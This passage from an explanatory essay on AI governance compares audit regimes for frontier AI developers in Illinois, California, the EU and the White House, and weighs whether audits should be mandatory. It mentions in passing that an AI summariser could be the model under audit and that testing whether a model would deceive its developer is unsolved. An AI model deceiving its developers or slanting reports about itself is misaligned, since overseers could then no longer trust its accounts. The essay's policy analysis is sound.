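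The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that inspects accounting firms. This body would hold auditors to government-approved standards and could revoke their accreditation. Auditors would have to wait before joining a company they had examined, and people leaving a company would face a similar wait before auditing it. The proposal's warning about companies that assess their own work also applies to the 737 MAX.

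Other parts of the plan are less convincing. AI could summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then have to trust the summariser, which might be the model under examination. Private auditors would also have no power to stop anything, so the company's board or a regulator would still have to act on their findings. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI and would gain business from the plan. Nobody has tested whether auditors at a higher level find more.

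### How the instruments compare

The table sets these arrangements against the features that mattered in older industries.

| Instrument | One safeguard in depth | Changes between audits | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Unannounced access | Follow-up of findings | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Not required | Company publishes framework changes and reports on new models | Company | None | Recommendations without deadlines | None |
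| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Not required | Not covered | Company, from auditors the state has vetted | None | None required | None |
| California experts' report | Possible, if the state's standards call for it | Continuous assessment | State might assign auditors | Not a headline recommendation | Regulators get unredacted findings | Emergency order, subject to court review |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Commission can test a model itself | New models, unless "similarly safe" | Company, except for the Commission's own evaluations | None; the Commission requests access | Commission can require fixes | Commission can require withdrawal |
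| White House Accord | Left open | Left to the company's internal team | Company | Left open | Board committee sees both reports | None |
| Brundage and colleagues' proposal | More likely at higher levels | Extra reviews and automatic monitoring | Company, with limits on shopping around and a search for other ways to pay | Not one of its eight principles | Reports to the board, sometimes to regulators | None |

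The lack of unannounced access is probably the least serious gap. In the Danish hospital trial, inspectors did not find more failures when they came unannounced, and an auditor with good logs can check what happened on days when nobody expected an audit. The lack of follow-up is more worrying, because BP and Commonwealth Bank both left accurate findings unresolved for years. A legislature could fix this at little expense by requiring every audit to begin with the previous year's findings, and by requiring the company to tell its board and the state which ones are still open.

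The Illinois audit requirement is also slow to take effect for this industry. It begins about 18 months after the governor signed the law. At Anthropic's 2025 pace, a company would release about ten models in that time.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation RAND, examined seven American regimes that make companies protect themselves against theft and sabotage, in fields including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Each regime needed a capable lead institution, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and penalties that companies take seriously. Regimes that were weak in one of these had less compliance and more frequent security gaps.

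Illinois's law provides for verification, and developers will pay the state's costs of administering it, which should help the state build a capable office. But the law's requirements are only as strict as each company's framework, and its penalties are small. California's two laws provide institutions and standards for auditors, but neither sets penalties for developers. The accord has none of the four in a form that outsiders can enforce.

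RAND also compared four possible systems for AI. It rated mandatory government standards highest for security and likely compliance, but also most burdensome for companies. That system would include on-site inspections, government attempts to break in, quarterly risk reports and the power to suspend operations. Industry certification scored medium-low on security, and self-regulation scored low. These ratings are the researchers' judgements from case studies and interviews, and they cover only security against thieves and spies, which is one part of a governance audit. The comparison is still useful because the American accord sits near the weak end of the range and the California experts' plan near the strong end.

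### Should audits be mandatory now?

The strongest argument against a mandate is that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, points out that there are no technical standards for testing dangerous capabilities and that few outside organisations can do the work. Assessors design their tests differently, so their results are hard to compare. A careful review of documents shows how a safeguard is meant to work but may miss how it performs under stress. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but the field has hardly any of its own. Auditors under time pressure will probably resort to checking what is easy to verify, such as signatures and dates.

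A legal duty can also change how companies treat auditors. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Anthropic let METR stay for eleven weeks though no law required it. If a mandate occupied the few skilled evaluators with routine reviews, they might do less of this voluntary work.

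Gujarat gives this view historical support. After 13 years of compulsory pollution audits there, most of the reports were still close to worthless.

The first argument for acting now is that rules came late in other industries. The American rule on managing plant changes took effect 18 years after Flixborough, Congress reformed financial auditing after Enron collapsed, and it changed aircraft certification after 346 people had died. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state senate, argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. These examples come from industries that had disasters, so they can't show how often early rules would have prevented one, but they do show that waiting does harm and that even after a disaster, legislatures need time to write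 a law and auditors need time to start.

When audits are voluntary, the developer with the most to hide can decline one or choose an evaluator who wants to be invited back. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's registry law, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being cautious because they hope the companies will invite them again. Making audits mandatory doesn't remove that pressure unless the state also controls who does them.

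The objection that standards are immature applies much more strongly to mandatory model tests than to mandatory checks of records. Nobody can yet write a lasting rule for how to test whether a model would deceive its developer. But auditors have known for decades how to sample 30 changes from a log and check for approvals, find the age of the oldest open finding, and compare what staff told a board with what they told each other. A law could require those checks now and leave the choice of model tests to a body that revises its criteria often, as SB 813 instructs California's agency to do.

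The Gujarat experiment also supports one argument for the mandate. Because the law already required audits, the researchers had hundreds of plants on which to try a better arrangement. Illinois's agency will recommend changes to the law every year from 2029, but it will have no second set of measurements to check the audits' accuracy. The state could get one by sending another team to repeat part of a random sample of audits. With so few large developers, it would need only a handful of repeats a year.
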